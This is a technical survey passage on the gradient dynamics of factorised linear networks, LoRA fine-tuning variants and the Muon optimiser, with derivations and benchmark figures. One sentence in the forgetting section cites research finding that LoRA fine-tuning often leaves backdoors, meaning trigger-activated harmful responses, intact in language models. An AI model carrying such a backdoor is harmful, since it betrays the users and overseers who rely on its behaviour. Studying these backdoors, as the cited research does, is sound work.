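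The sign of $c$ makes no difference to $W$ in these square networks, but it matters when the numbers of inputs and outputs differ. In a network with more inputs than outputs and a hidden layer as narrow as the output, a large $W_2$ reaches every output direction, and a fast-learning $W_1$ can supply whatever the target requires. If $W_1$ is large instead, it passes on only a few directions of the input, and the network cannot fit the target until $W_1$ has slowly turned. From this argument, Kunin and colleagues concluded that narrowing networks become lazy when the imbalance is large and positive, and widening networks when it is large and negative. The opposite sign delays rich learning in each case.

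*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) derives exact formulas for two-layer networks with this uniform imbalance throughout training. The formulas require uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. If $W$ starts with the target's singular vectors, the curve of each singular value over time becomes S-shaped as $c$ approaches zero, while for large $|c|$ each singular value approaches its target as $1-e^{-|c|t}$, at the same rate for every mode.

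The solution also shows that the network stores the structure of the task mostly in the smaller layer. With singular values 8 and 1 and $c=20$, the first layer has singular values of about 1.7 and 0.22, while those of the second layer are nearly equal, at about 4.8 and 4.5.

### What the two studies tested

Dominé and colleagues' formulas exactly matched simulations at imbalances of $-2$, 0 and 2. They also simulated narrowing, square and widening networks, and the kernel distances confirmed the effect of the imbalance's sign. In another task, the network had to reverse an association it had already learned, which is the matrix version of changing the sign of a product. Balanced networks stalled near zero, while unbalanced ones succeeded. After training on a small set of living things and their features, networks with larger positive imbalance were better at extending a new feature to items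 they had not seen it with. All of these tests used two-layer linear networks.

Kunin and colleagues checked their single-output solution against simulated gradient flow, then trained wide two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a narrower one. With 100 inputs, starting with small weights and a positive imbalance gave the lowest test loss. This start is lazy in a linear network but rich in a ReLU network, because the fast first layer changes which inputs activate each hidden unit early in training. In further experiments, they made the first layer learn faster by reducing its starting weights. Image networks then developed clearer edge detectors, other networks needed fewer examples to learn synthetic hierarchical tasks, and a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic began to generalise sooner after memorising its training data. These results concern the speed of the first layer in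 nonlinear networks and do not test the formula for $W$.

### How small the imbalance must be

For two scalars, the true multiplier is $\sqrt{1+c^2/(4w^2)}$ times the balanced value $2|w|$. The error is below 1% if $|c|<0.28\,|w|$ and below 10% if $|c|<0.92\,|w|$. With one output, imbalance causes a larger error perpendicular to $W$ than along it. If $c=0.1\,\lVert W\rVert$, the balanced formula is off by 5% in the perpendicular directions and by 0.1% along $W$.

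At depth $N$, we can predict how a mode moves only if the imbalance is small compared with $\sigma_r^{2/N}$, the mode's squared singular value in a balanced layer. At depth 2, an imbalance one tenth as large as $\sigma_r^{2/N}$ gives errors of a few per cent. Watanabe and colleagues' error bound for one output contains the same ratio.

In the $100\times100$ completion networks of Arora and colleagues, for example, the starting weights have standard deviation 0.001, so the largest singular value of each layer starts at about 0.02. The eigenvalues of the imbalance are therefore at most about 0.0004 in size. At depth 2, the balanced formula is accurate to a few per cent for a mode that has grown past about 0.004, but unreliable for a mode of size 0.0001. It therefore describes the growth of large modes better than the initial period when they are still small.

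### Random initialisation

*LeCun initialisation*, a common scheme, gives each weight a variance of one divided by the number of inputs to its layer. Dominé and colleagues showed that under this scheme, the imbalance of a two-layer network approaches a multiple of the identity as the network becomes infinitely wide. Their exact solutions may therefore approximate training from some initialisations used in practice.

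Widening the hidden layer without shrinking the weights also makes training lazier. Kunin and colleagues cite a result by Tu and colleagues for two Gaussian layers with a hidden layer much wider than the input and the output. The product approximately follows the equation for uniform imbalance, with $c$ equal to the hidden width times the variance of the weights. For weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, $c$ is 0.01 at a width of 100 and 1 at a width of 10,000.

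### Weight decay and deliberate balancing

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the imbalance exponentially under gradient flow. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) derives the matching rule for gradient descent: each step multiplies the imbalance by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, apart from terms of order $\eta^2$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01 and $\lambda$ of 0.0005, halving the imbalance takes about 69,000 steps, so a short run may leave most of it in place. A lemma of Kobayashi and colleagues shows that the exponential decay also applies to two adjacent linear layers inside a larger network. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses this lemma to avoid assuming a balanced start.

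Lindsey and Menon prove that balanced layers have the smallest sum of squared weights, and they use this to propose an idealised picture of training in two stages. A fast process first balances the layers without changing $W$, and gradient flow then changes $W$ while keeping the layers balanced. The slow decay in the example above does not fit this picture, because the picture requires balancing to be much faster than learning.

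Balancing the layers deliberately, before or during training, is another option. Lindsey and Menon give an explicit flow for this purpose. In terms of the imbalances $D_j=W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}-W_jW_j^\top$, with $D_0=D_N=0$, it reads

$$\frac{dW_j}{dt}=2\,(D_jW_j-W_jD_{j-1}).$$

When we add up the effects on the product, neighbouring terms cancel, so $W$ stays fixed while the layers converge to a balanced set. For the scalars $a=4$ and $b=1$, the flow shrinks $a$ and raises $b$ until both are 2.

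*Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization Under Random Initialization* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on the squared imbalances to the loss. The penalty's gradient produces this same flow up to a constant. With the penalty, Luo, Gao and colleagues prove that gradient descent on four random layers can fit a target whose singular values are all equal, though for real matrices the guarantee covers only about half of the random starts. They also prove that exactly balanced real layers fail to reach zero loss with probability at least one half, so enforcing balance brings back the barrier at zero.

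### Large steps

Finite steps break the conservation law even without weight decay. One step of gradient descent changes the imbalance $D_j$ by

$$\eta^2\left[\Bigl(\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{j+1}}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{j+1}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j}\Bigl(\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\right].$$

For two scalars, this can only shrink the imbalance at moderate step sizes, but with several inputs and one output, steps can also create imbalance. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, derived the exact rule, which in the notation used here is

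$$c\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta^2\lVert G\rVert^2)\,c-\eta^2\bigl(\lVert W_1\rVert^2\lVert G\rVert^2-(W_1\cdot G)^2\bigr).$$

The last term vanishes only if the gradient is parallel to $W_1$. From a balanced start, any other gradient makes $c$ negative, which slows the turning of $W$. The effect is small at small learning rates. For example, if $\eta=0.001$ and the gradient and $W_1$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, a step changes $c$ by $10^{-6}$.

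Imbalance shrinks much faster near the stability limit. For two scalars with imbalance $c$ and a target of 1, the curvature at a minimum is $\sqrt{c^2+4}$, and the minimum is stable only if this curvature is below $2/\eta$. At $\eta=0.9$, that requires $|c|<0.97$. If training starts close to a minimum with $c=1.2$, the error oscillates and grows. The oscillations reduce $c$ until the minimum is stable, and then they die out. Hofmann's approximation gives a final imbalance of about 0.8, so the layers become only partly balanced.

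Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, studied learning rates above the stability limit for even a balanced minimum, where a mode with target $s$ has curvature $S=Ns^{2-2/N}$. They proved that for learning rates between $2/S$ and $2\sqrt2/S$, the gap between the layers' squared singular values shrinks at every step and tends to zero. At depth 3 with a target of 8, the curvature is 48 and the range is about 0.042 to 0.059.

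The proof covers a fully observed target, with the last layer starting at zero and all the others at the same small multiple of the identity. Training that reaches full balance also keeps oscillating around the minimum instead of settling there. Larger modes have lower learning-rate limits, so a rate can be too high for the largest mode and still let the others converge. With targets 2 and 1 at depth 2, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A rate of 0.55 makes only the larger mode oscillate, and the smaller one can keep some of its imbalance.

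Momentum, which gradient flow also leaves out, can add imbalance. In the network experiments of *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), imbalance contributed about two to five times as much to the differences between pairs of trained networks under momentum as it did when the final layers followed gradient flow.

### Gradient noise

*Stochastic gradient descent* estimates each gradient from a random sample of the data, so its updates are noisy. If the noise persists at the minimum, the updates keep changing the imbalance after the average error reaches zero. Hofmann analysed two scalars with a target of 1, adding fresh noise of standard deviation $\nu$ to the target at every step. Near balance, the imbalance shrinks at an average rate of about $\eta^2\nu^2/(1-\eta)$ per step. With $\nu=0.1$, reducing it by a factor of $e$ takes about 9,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 200 at 0.5.

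Whether noise balances the layers depends on its source. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that sampling noise drives two scalar factors to equal size, because this noise, like the gradient, respects the symmetry of the product. Independent noise added directly to the weights lacks this symmetry and makes the imbalance wander without limit.

According to *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), sampling noise in larger models balances the amount of gradient noise across the layers, which can leave the weights themselves unbalanced. When weight decay is also present, the final imbalance is larger if the noise is strong and smaller if the decay is strong.

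*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) measures the ratio of the imbalance to the size of the layers' weights during training at depths 2 and 4. In networks that started unbalanced, this ratio fell but never came close to its value in networks that started balanced. It fell mostly because the weights grew, which makes the balanced formula more accurate even when the imbalance itself barely changes.

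## Low-rank adapters: a product added to a frozen matrix

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on data for a particular task. Full fine-tuning of a large language model changes billions of weights and needs a great deal of memory, mainly for the running averages that optimisers such as Adam store for every weight. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains a thin product on top of it:

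$$W=W_0+BA .$$

If $W_0$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times n$, where the rank $r$ is small, such as 8. For a $4096\times4096$ matrix at rank 8, the two factors contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. The product $BA$ is a depth-2 linear network with a narrow hidden layer, so gradient descent on $B$ and $A$ transforms the gradient here too.

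### The flow of the sum

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, at the current value of $W_0+BA$. As in any two-layer product, the gradient is $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$. Since $W_0$ does not move, the general flow for two layers becomes

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\frac{d(BA)}{dt}=-\bigl(BB^\top G+G\,A^\top A\bigr).$$

Most implementations multiply $BA$ by a constant $s$, which multiplies the right side by $s^2$.

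The pretrained matrix $W_0$ influences $G$, but its singular values do not appear in the preconditioner, which favours the adapter's directions. Suppose $W_0$ is diagonal with entries 8 and 1, and a balanced rank-one adapter has a singular value of 0.1 along the second axis. The preconditioner then multiplies the second diagonal entry of $G$ by 0.2, each off-diagonal entry by 0.1 and the first diagonal entry by 0. To first order, the update therefore does not change the weights along the largest mode of $W_0$.

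The PiSSA variant moves the $r$ largest modes of $W_0$ into the adapter at the start and freezes the remainder. The large pretrained modes then get large multipliers, which also make the loss more sharply curved in the factors. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured a much larger maximum curvature for PiSSA than for plain LoRA. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the best learning rates of the two methods differed by a factor of 10.

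### The usual start

LoRA normally starts with $B=0$ and a random $A$, so that the model's output is initially unchanged. The gradient for $A$ is then zero, so the first step moves only $B$ and changes $W$ by $-\eta\,GA^\top A$. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, since $A^\top$ reduces each row of $G$ to $r$ numbers and $A$ expands them again. The component of each row orthogonal to the row space of $A$ is lost.

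A small example shows the loss:

$$A=(1,\,0),\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad GA^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second column of the gradient has no effect on the first step, even with Adam. Adam's first step replaces each entry of $GA^\top$ with its sign, which changes $B$, but $B$ still multiplies $A=(1,0)$, so the second column of $BA$ stays zero.

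With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent sets $B$ to $(-0.1,-0.3)^\top$. Now $A$ has a gradient too. If $G$ stays the same, a second step gives $A=(1.1,\,0.14)$ and

$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}-0.22&-0.028\\-0.66&-0.084\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad -0.2\,G=\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&-0.4\\-0.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

for two steps of full fine-tuning. The second column has begun to move, but it has covered only about a tenth of the distance. Half of that movement comes from the $\eta^2$ term that the flow leaves out.

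In special cases the missing direction never appears. *HRP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an adapter trained to match a target matrix under squared loss never learns a target mode if its starting factors are orthogonal to both of that mode's singular vectors. For example, if the target is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, an adapter that starts with $A=(1,0)$ learns the mode of size 1 and leaves the mode of size 4 at zero. A random $A$ almost never satisfies the condition exactly. With $A=(1,\,0.001)$, the adapter eventually learns the larger mode instead, but that mode first has to grow from a very small value.

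The usual start is also unbalanced. The imbalance $B^\top B-AA^\top$ begins at $-AA^\top$, and gradient flow conserves it. If the entries of $A$ are independent with variance $1/n$ and $r$ is much smaller than $n$, then $AA^\top$ is close to the identity, so the imbalance is close to $c=-1$ in every direction. While the adapter's singular values are well below 1, the multiplier is about 1 for every gradient component inside the row space of $A$, and the usual advantage of large modes is absent. Outside the row space, the multiplier is at most

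$$\tfrac12\bigl(\sqrt{c^2+4\sigma^2}-|c|\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of $BA$. For $\sigma=0.1$ this is about 0.01, so $A$ turns towards new input directions roughly 100 times more slowly than $B$ learns within the old ones. At $\sigma=1$ the two multipliers are 0.62 and 1.62, and the restriction to the original row space has largely gone.

Chen and colleagues also bounded the difference between ordinary LoRA and a version that never trains $A$. The bound grows with the square of the training time, so the two versions stay close early on. With $A$ frozen at random, the adapter captures on average only $r/n$ of the squared size of the target, which is 0.2% for $n=4096$ and $r=8$. Even so, Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which the frozen version performed about as well as ordinary LoRA on real tasks, so distance from one particular target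 matrix is evidently a poor guide to task performance.

### Starting factors taken from the gradient

One remedy is to replace the random row space with one that suits the task. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, proposed LoRA-One, which computes the full gradient once, at the pretrained weights. With the singular value decomposition $-G=PSQ^\top$, their theoretical version starts from

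$$B_0=\sqrt{\gamma}\,P_rS_r^{1/2},\qquad A_0=\sqrt{\gamma}\,S_r^{1/2}Q_r^\top ,$$

where the subscript $r$ keeps the $r$ largest modes and $\gamma$ sets the scale. The product is the best rank-$r$ approximation of one full gradient step with learning rate $\gamma$. The factors are also exactly balanced, since $B_0^\top B_0$ and $A_0A_0^\top$ both equal $\gamma S_r$. In the $2\times2$ example, the largest mode of $G$ contains 99.6% of its squared size, while the first column, which the start $A=(1,0)$ preserves, contains 33%.

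The practical version drops $S_r$ from both factors for numerical stability and subtracts their starting product from $W_0$ so that the model's initial outputs do not change. The factors remain balanced. Under plain gradient descent, the first step moves $W$ along the $r$ largest modes of $G$, scaling each mode by the same factor.

Zhang and colleagues tested LoRA-One at rank 8 with an additional correction, which mattered little at that rank. They fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model, on tasks from the language-understanding benchmark GLUE. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy rose from 72.8% with plain LoRA to 81.1% with LoRA-One. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same, it rose from 68.4% to 86.8%. On the much larger MNLI dataset, it rose only from 85.3% to 85.8%. With Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters,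 the score rose from 46.9% to 53.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 15.7% to 21.0% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Full fine-tuning scored higher on both, at 59.4% and 35.3%.

LoRA-GA, an earlier method, takes $A$ from the first $r$ right singular vectors of the gradient and $B$ from the *next* $r$ left singular vectors. The two terms of the flow then cover different modes, so the first step can follow $2r$ of them. But the starting product pairs vectors from different modes. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of a linear task, LoRA-GA's error stayed high throughout training.

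He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, object that a single gradient predicts little about the later path of training. Their method takes 64 trial steps with a memory-saving optimiser, averages the gradients, restores the pretrained weights and builds balanced factors from the average. With T5-base, it averaged 88.62 on five GLUE tasks, 0.85 points above LoRA-GA. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the strongest competing method by 1.03 points on GSM8K and 0.87 on HumanEval. LoRA-GA² also gives different layers different ranks, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the starting directions.

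He and Fan support the trial steps with an analysis of the loss $\tfrac12\lVert W-W^\star\rVert^2$. But the first gradient of that loss is $W_0-W^\star$, which already has the singular vectors of the required change. Extra steps can help by averaging out noise, or when the loss has unequal curvature and the gradient changes direction during training.

### Cancelling the distortion

Another group of methods changes the updates. Zhang and Pilanci (2024), in *Riemannian Preconditioned LoRA for Fine-Tuning Foundation Models*, measure a change to a factor by its effect on the product, $\lVert B\,dA\rVert^2+\lVert dB\,A\rVert^2$, instead of by its own size. Steepest descent under this metric gives

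$$A\leftarrow A-\eta\,(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top G,\qquad B\leftarrow B-\eta\,GA^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

The matrices to invert are only $r\times r$, so the extra cost is negligible. Since $B^\top B$ has no inverse at $B=0$, the implementation adds a small multiple of the identity. To first order, $W$ moves by

$$-\eta\,(P_BG+GP_A),$$

where $P_B$ projects onto the column space of $B$ and $P_A$ onto the row space of $A$. The multiplier is 2 for gradient components inside both spaces, 1 for those inside only one and 0 for the rest. The adapter's singular values no longer matter, and neither does the way the product divides its size between $B$ and $A$.

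The correction helped stochastic gradient descent much more than AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that most practitioners use. On nine GLUE tasks with Mistral 7B at rank 16, it raised the average score from 71.21 to 80.36 with stochastic gradient descent and from 88.28 to 89.01 with AdamW. AdamW already rescales each weight's step, which probably removes much of the difference in scale between the factors.

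The remaining double weight comes from counting the overlap of the two spaces twice. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Pro*, remove it by choosing the factor updates whose combined effect on $W$ is as close as possible to $G$. With $s=1$, they replace the ordinary gradients for $A$ and $B$ by

$$g_A=(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top G+XA,\qquad g_B=(I-P_B)\,GA^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}-BX .$$

The matrix $X$ can be anything, because its two contributions to the product cancel. Wang and colleagues choose it to keep $g_A$ and $g_B$ close to the ordinary gradients. The multiplier is now 1 for every component that the adapter can reach.

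After one step of the $2\times2$ example, with $A=(1,0)$ and $B=(-0.1,-0.3)^\top$, the methods transform the same gradient as follows:

| Method | Transformed gradient, to first order |
|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | $\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.14\\3.3&0.42\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Riemannian preconditioning | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1.4\\6&4.2\end{pmatrix}$ |
| LoRA-Pro | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1.4\\3&4.2\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Full fine-tuning | $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$ |

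At rank 8, LoRA-Pro raised the average over five GLUE tasks with T5-base from 82.08 to 88.44, slightly above the 87.91 from full fine-tuning. With Llama-2-7B, it raised GSM8K from 42.08 to 57.57 and HumanEval from 14.76 to 22.97.

Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*, point out that correcting the gradient is not enough when the optimiser has a memory. Adam's running average for $B$ contains gradients from earlier steps, when $A$ was different, so multiplying it by the current $A$ distorts them. LoFT converts the stored average $M$ at each step:

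$$M\;\leftarrow\;\beta\,M\,(A_{\text{old}}A^\top)(AA^\top)^{-1}+(1-\beta)\,GA^\top(AA^\top)^{-1},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the average that Adam keeps. It corrects the average of squared gradients as well, and it updates $B$ and $A$ in turn, which eliminates the $\eta^2$ term. At full rank, the method becomes exactly AdamW on $W$.

On eight commonsense tasks at rank 16, LoFT scored 76.08 against LoRA's 73.57 with LLaMA-7B, 80.46 against 68.69 with LLaMA2-7B, and 85.63 against 84.97 with LLaMA3-8B. The large gap with LLaMA2-7B is partly due to a weak baseline, since plain LoRA did worse on that model than on the older LLaMA-7B. LoFT needs up to 26% more memory than LoRA. Leaving out the correction for squared gradients reduces the increase to under 6% and lowers accuracy by about 0.1%. A version for the Muon optimiser does not need that correction.

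*ODELoRA* (Gao and Tan, 2026) uses the freedom in $X$ to keep the factors balanced, so that neither becomes much larger than the other. Its differential equation moves $W$ in the same direction as LoRA-Pro. Gao and Tan solve the equation with Runge–Kutta methods, which combine several gradient evaluations per step to follow the solution more accurately. The method converged as predicted when recovering matrices from linear measurements, and it was more stable than competing methods on networks that solve physical equations. Gao and Tan did not test it on language models.

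### The part of the gradient outside the adapter's reach

Like any low-rank product, the adapter has frozen directions, and no choice of factor updates can reach them. Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization*, write the part of the gradient that lies outside both the column space of $B$ and the row space of $A$ as

$$G_\perp=(I-P_B)\,G\,(I-P_A).$$

In the $2\times2$ example, the second column of $G_\perp$ is $(0.6,\,-0.2)^\top$, the difference between the last two rows of the table. For a $4096\times4096$ matrix at rank 8, the reachable directions span at most 65,472 of 16.8 million dimensions. A good initialisation makes these directions more useful, and later steps can change them, but none of the corrections above can restore $G_\perp$ at the current step. The total change $BA$ never exceeds rank $r$.

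Ouyang and colleagues recover $G_\perp$ by no longer freezing $W_0$. Their method, GDLoRA, trains the factors with ordinary AdamW and subtracts a multiple of $G_\perp$ from $W_0$ at every step. On six mathematics tasks with Llama-3-8B, plain LoRA averaged 67.51, LoRA-Pro 68.86, GDLoRA 70.01 and full fine-tuning 70.63. When they instead applied the reachable part of the gradient to $W_0$, GLUE scores fell with one model and barely rose with another. In these experiments, the missing directions mattered more than the distortion of the available ones. With GDLoRA, the total change no longer has low rank, so it cannot be stored as a small adapter.

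### Comparisons with tuned learning rates

As in the gas-sensor experiments, a comparison at one shared learning rate can be misleading, and the MRPC results suggest that it was here. Plain LoRA scored 68.38% in both the LoRA-Pro and the LoRA-One experiments. Zhang and colleagues got the same score from a single step of full gradient descent, so plain LoRA had probably learned very little by the end of its run. On GSM8K, the two papers report the same 59.36 for full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, but different scores for plain LoRA at the same rank, 42.08 and 46.89.

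Lee et al. found that only one of 64 papers on LoRA variants had tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then ran their own hyperparameter search on nine variants, including LoRA-GA and LoFT, using models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. When the learning rate was tuned for each method, the best scores of all nine variants and plain LoRA were within 1–2% of one another. He et al. similarly found, in more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants, that well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

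These results weaken the case for correcting the preconditioner, but they do not show that it is useless. Lee and colleagues did not test LoRA-Pro or Riemannian preconditioning. Zhang and Pilanci tuned the learning rate for each method when they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write restaurant descriptions, and their correction still raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference texts. The score rose from 66.6 to 69.2 for stochastic gradient descent and from 68.9 to 69.6 for AdamW.

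Theory also suggests that a correction should matter more when the required change has widely spread singular values. For a linear model with nearly uncorrelated inputs, Zhang and colleagues bounded the number of steps that plain gradient descent needs from their gradient-based start. The bound grows as $\kappa^3$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of the required change. Adding the $r\times r$ inverses that Zhang and Pilanci use makes the rate independent of $\kappa$. A higher rank tends to increase $\kappa$ because it brings in smaller singular values. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with AdamW, the inverses made no consistent difference at rank 8, but at rank 128 they raised MRPC accuracy from 87.3% to 88.4%.

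### Forgetting and the low-rank limit

Full fine-tuning can erase earlier abilities, so matching it is not always the right goal. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports five runs in which BERT, a small language model, learned several tasks one after another. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA, so part of the reason for the smaller drop with LoRA may be that the model learned less to begin with.

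*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports more forgetting at rank 64 than at rank 1. A simple reason is that the rank limits how many independent input directions the adapter can affect. At rank 8, a layer with 4,096 inputs has at least 4,088 independent input directions for which $BAx=0$, and the adapter doesn't change the layer's response to them. LoRA-Pro and LoFT have the same limit, so they should keep this protection, but they could lose any that comes from $A$ turning slowly.

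The experiments on BERT and on different ranks cannot separate these two causes, because they change the number of trainable directions along with the preconditioner. A direct test would compare plain and corrected LoRA at the same rank, after both have learned the new task equally well. The theory is also unsettled. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) calls the mechanism poorly understood and analyses it through the margin, the distance by which a classifier gets its pretraining examples right. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) argues that low rank alone does not explain when LoRA preserves old behaviour. It studies backdoors, which are harmful responses to a secret trigger that an attacker has trained into a model. Preservation is a defect in this case, because LoRA often leaves the backdoor working where full fine-tuning would weaken it.

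## Muon: an optimiser that flattens the update

Some of the corrected LoRA methods undo the effect of factorisation by dividing out the factors' singular values. *Muon*, an optimiser for hidden layers that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead keeps the singular vectors of each layer's gradient and makes all the gradient's singular values equal. When the layers form a product, this removes part of the depth-induced preconditioner and usually ends one-at-a-time learning.

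### The step

Let $USV^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of the gradient for one layer. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta\,USV^\top$ from the layer, and Muon subtracts $\eta\,UV^\top$. If the gradient has singular values 5 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the layer 500 times as far along the first direction as along the second, while Muon moves it equally far along both.

In practice Muon first adds momentum to the gradient, and it approximates $UV^\top$ because a full decomposition at every step would take too long. The approximation, *Newton–Schulz iteration*, divides the gradient by its norm and then repeats a step such as

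$$X\;\leftarrow\;\tfrac32X-\tfrac12XX^\top X .$$

Each repetition keeps the singular vectors and pushes every singular value between 0 and 1 towards 1. A tiny singular value grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per repetition, or about 7.6 over five, so one that starts at 0.001 stays below 0.01. Long (2026) proved in *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank* that this limit can affect training when two factors start small. Under an extra condition, enough repetitions let training bypass the first rank-one plateau of gradient descent. In one constructed example, the minimum is four.

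Most of the theory omits momentum and uses the exact $UV^\top$. When the network has a single output, every layer's gradient has rank one, so this simplified Muon has only one nonzero singular value to change and just gives the step a fixed length.

### Two aligned factors

Suppose two balanced layers have to fit a fully observed target with singular values $s_r$ under squared loss, and $W$ already has the target's singular vectors. The layers are then $W_2=UAQ^\top$ and $W_1=QAV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ now hold the singular vectors of $W$, $Q$ is a rotation and $A$ is diagonal with entries $a_r=\sqrt{\sigma_r}$. The layer gradients are

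$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1}=Q\,\mathrm{diag}\bigl(a_r(\sigma_r-s_r)\bigr)V^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2}=U\,\mathrm{diag}\bigl(a_r(\sigma_r-s_r)\bigr)Q^\top .$$

As long as $\sigma_r$ is below $s_r$, the diagonal entry is negative, and Muon replaces it by $-1$. In the limit of small steps, every $a_r$ therefore grows at speed 1, and since $\sigma_r=a_r^2$,

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=2\sqrt{\sigma_r},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=2\sigma_r(s_r-\sigma_r)$$

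under gradient flow. From a start near zero, the solution under Muon is $\sigma_r=t^2$ until the mode reaches its target at time $\sqrt{s_r}$. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give this derivation and credit the result to Vasudeva and colleagues.

Under Muon, small modes finish first. With target singular values of 4 and 1, both singular values of $W$ equal 1 at time 1, which completes the smaller mode, and the larger one reaches 4 at time 2. Gradient flow would instead first bring $W$ close to a rank-one matrix with singular values 4 and 0. The effective rank therefore falls from 2 to about 1.65 under Muon, but rises from 1 to about 1.65 under gradient flow.

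### The half of the depth effect that remains

Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, extend the calculation to any depth, again for balanced layers that share the target's singular vectors. Their equation separates the contribution of the factorisation from that of the optimiser. Under gradient flow, the multiplier $N\sigma^{2-2/N}$ contains the power $\sigma^{1-1/N}$ twice, for two different reasons:

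- The gradient of each layer contains the other $N-1$ layers, so its size along a mode is $\sigma^{1-1/N}\,|\sigma-s|$.
- A change in one layer passes through the other $N-1$ layers on its way to the product, which multiplies it by $\sigma^{1-1/N}$ again.

Muon sets the size of the layer gradient to 1. This removes one power of $\sigma^{1-1/N}$ together with the slope $|\sigma-s|$, and leaves

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=N\sigma^{1-\frac1N}\quad\text{while }\sigma<s .$$

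Large singular values therefore still change faster than small ones. For singular values 8 and 1 at depth 3, the ratio of speeds is 4, the square root of the preconditioner's ratio of 16. Because Muon also discards the slopes, the large mode can even move faster relative to the small one than it does under gradient descent. At depth 2, let $W$ have diagonal entries 8 and 1 and let $G$ have diagonal entries 1 and 4. Gradient flow moves the two modes at speeds 16 and 8, and Muon moves them at about 5.7 and 2.

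But the remaining factor does not make the modes grow in order of size. Each layer's singular values all grow at the same speed, so a mode takes a time of $\sigma^{1/N}-\sigma_0^{1/N}$ to grow from $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma$. This time stays finite as $\sigma_0$ shrinks to zero, whereas the waiting time under gradient flow grows without limit. As in the earlier comparison, the table gives the times at which two modes with targets 2 and 1, both starting at $10^{-6}$, reach half their targets. Time is in different units for the two optimisers, so only times under the same optimiser are comparable.

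| Depth | Gradient flow: target 2 | Gradient flow: target 1 | Muon: target 2 | Muon: target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 49.7 | 99.1 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 250 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Greater depth separates the modes under gradient flow and brings them closer together under Muon.

When more than one matrix fits the data, losing the order can change which one training reaches. In the earlier example with two diagonal weights and the loss $\tfrac12(2w_{11}+w_{22}-2)^2$, gradient flow from a tiny start ends at $(0.8,\,0.4)$ for a single matrix and near $(1,\,0)$ at depth 2. Under Muon, both weights grow equally even though the loss is twice as steep in $w_{11}$ as in $w_{22}$, so training ends at $(0.67,\,0.67)$ at every depth and the preference for low rank disappears.

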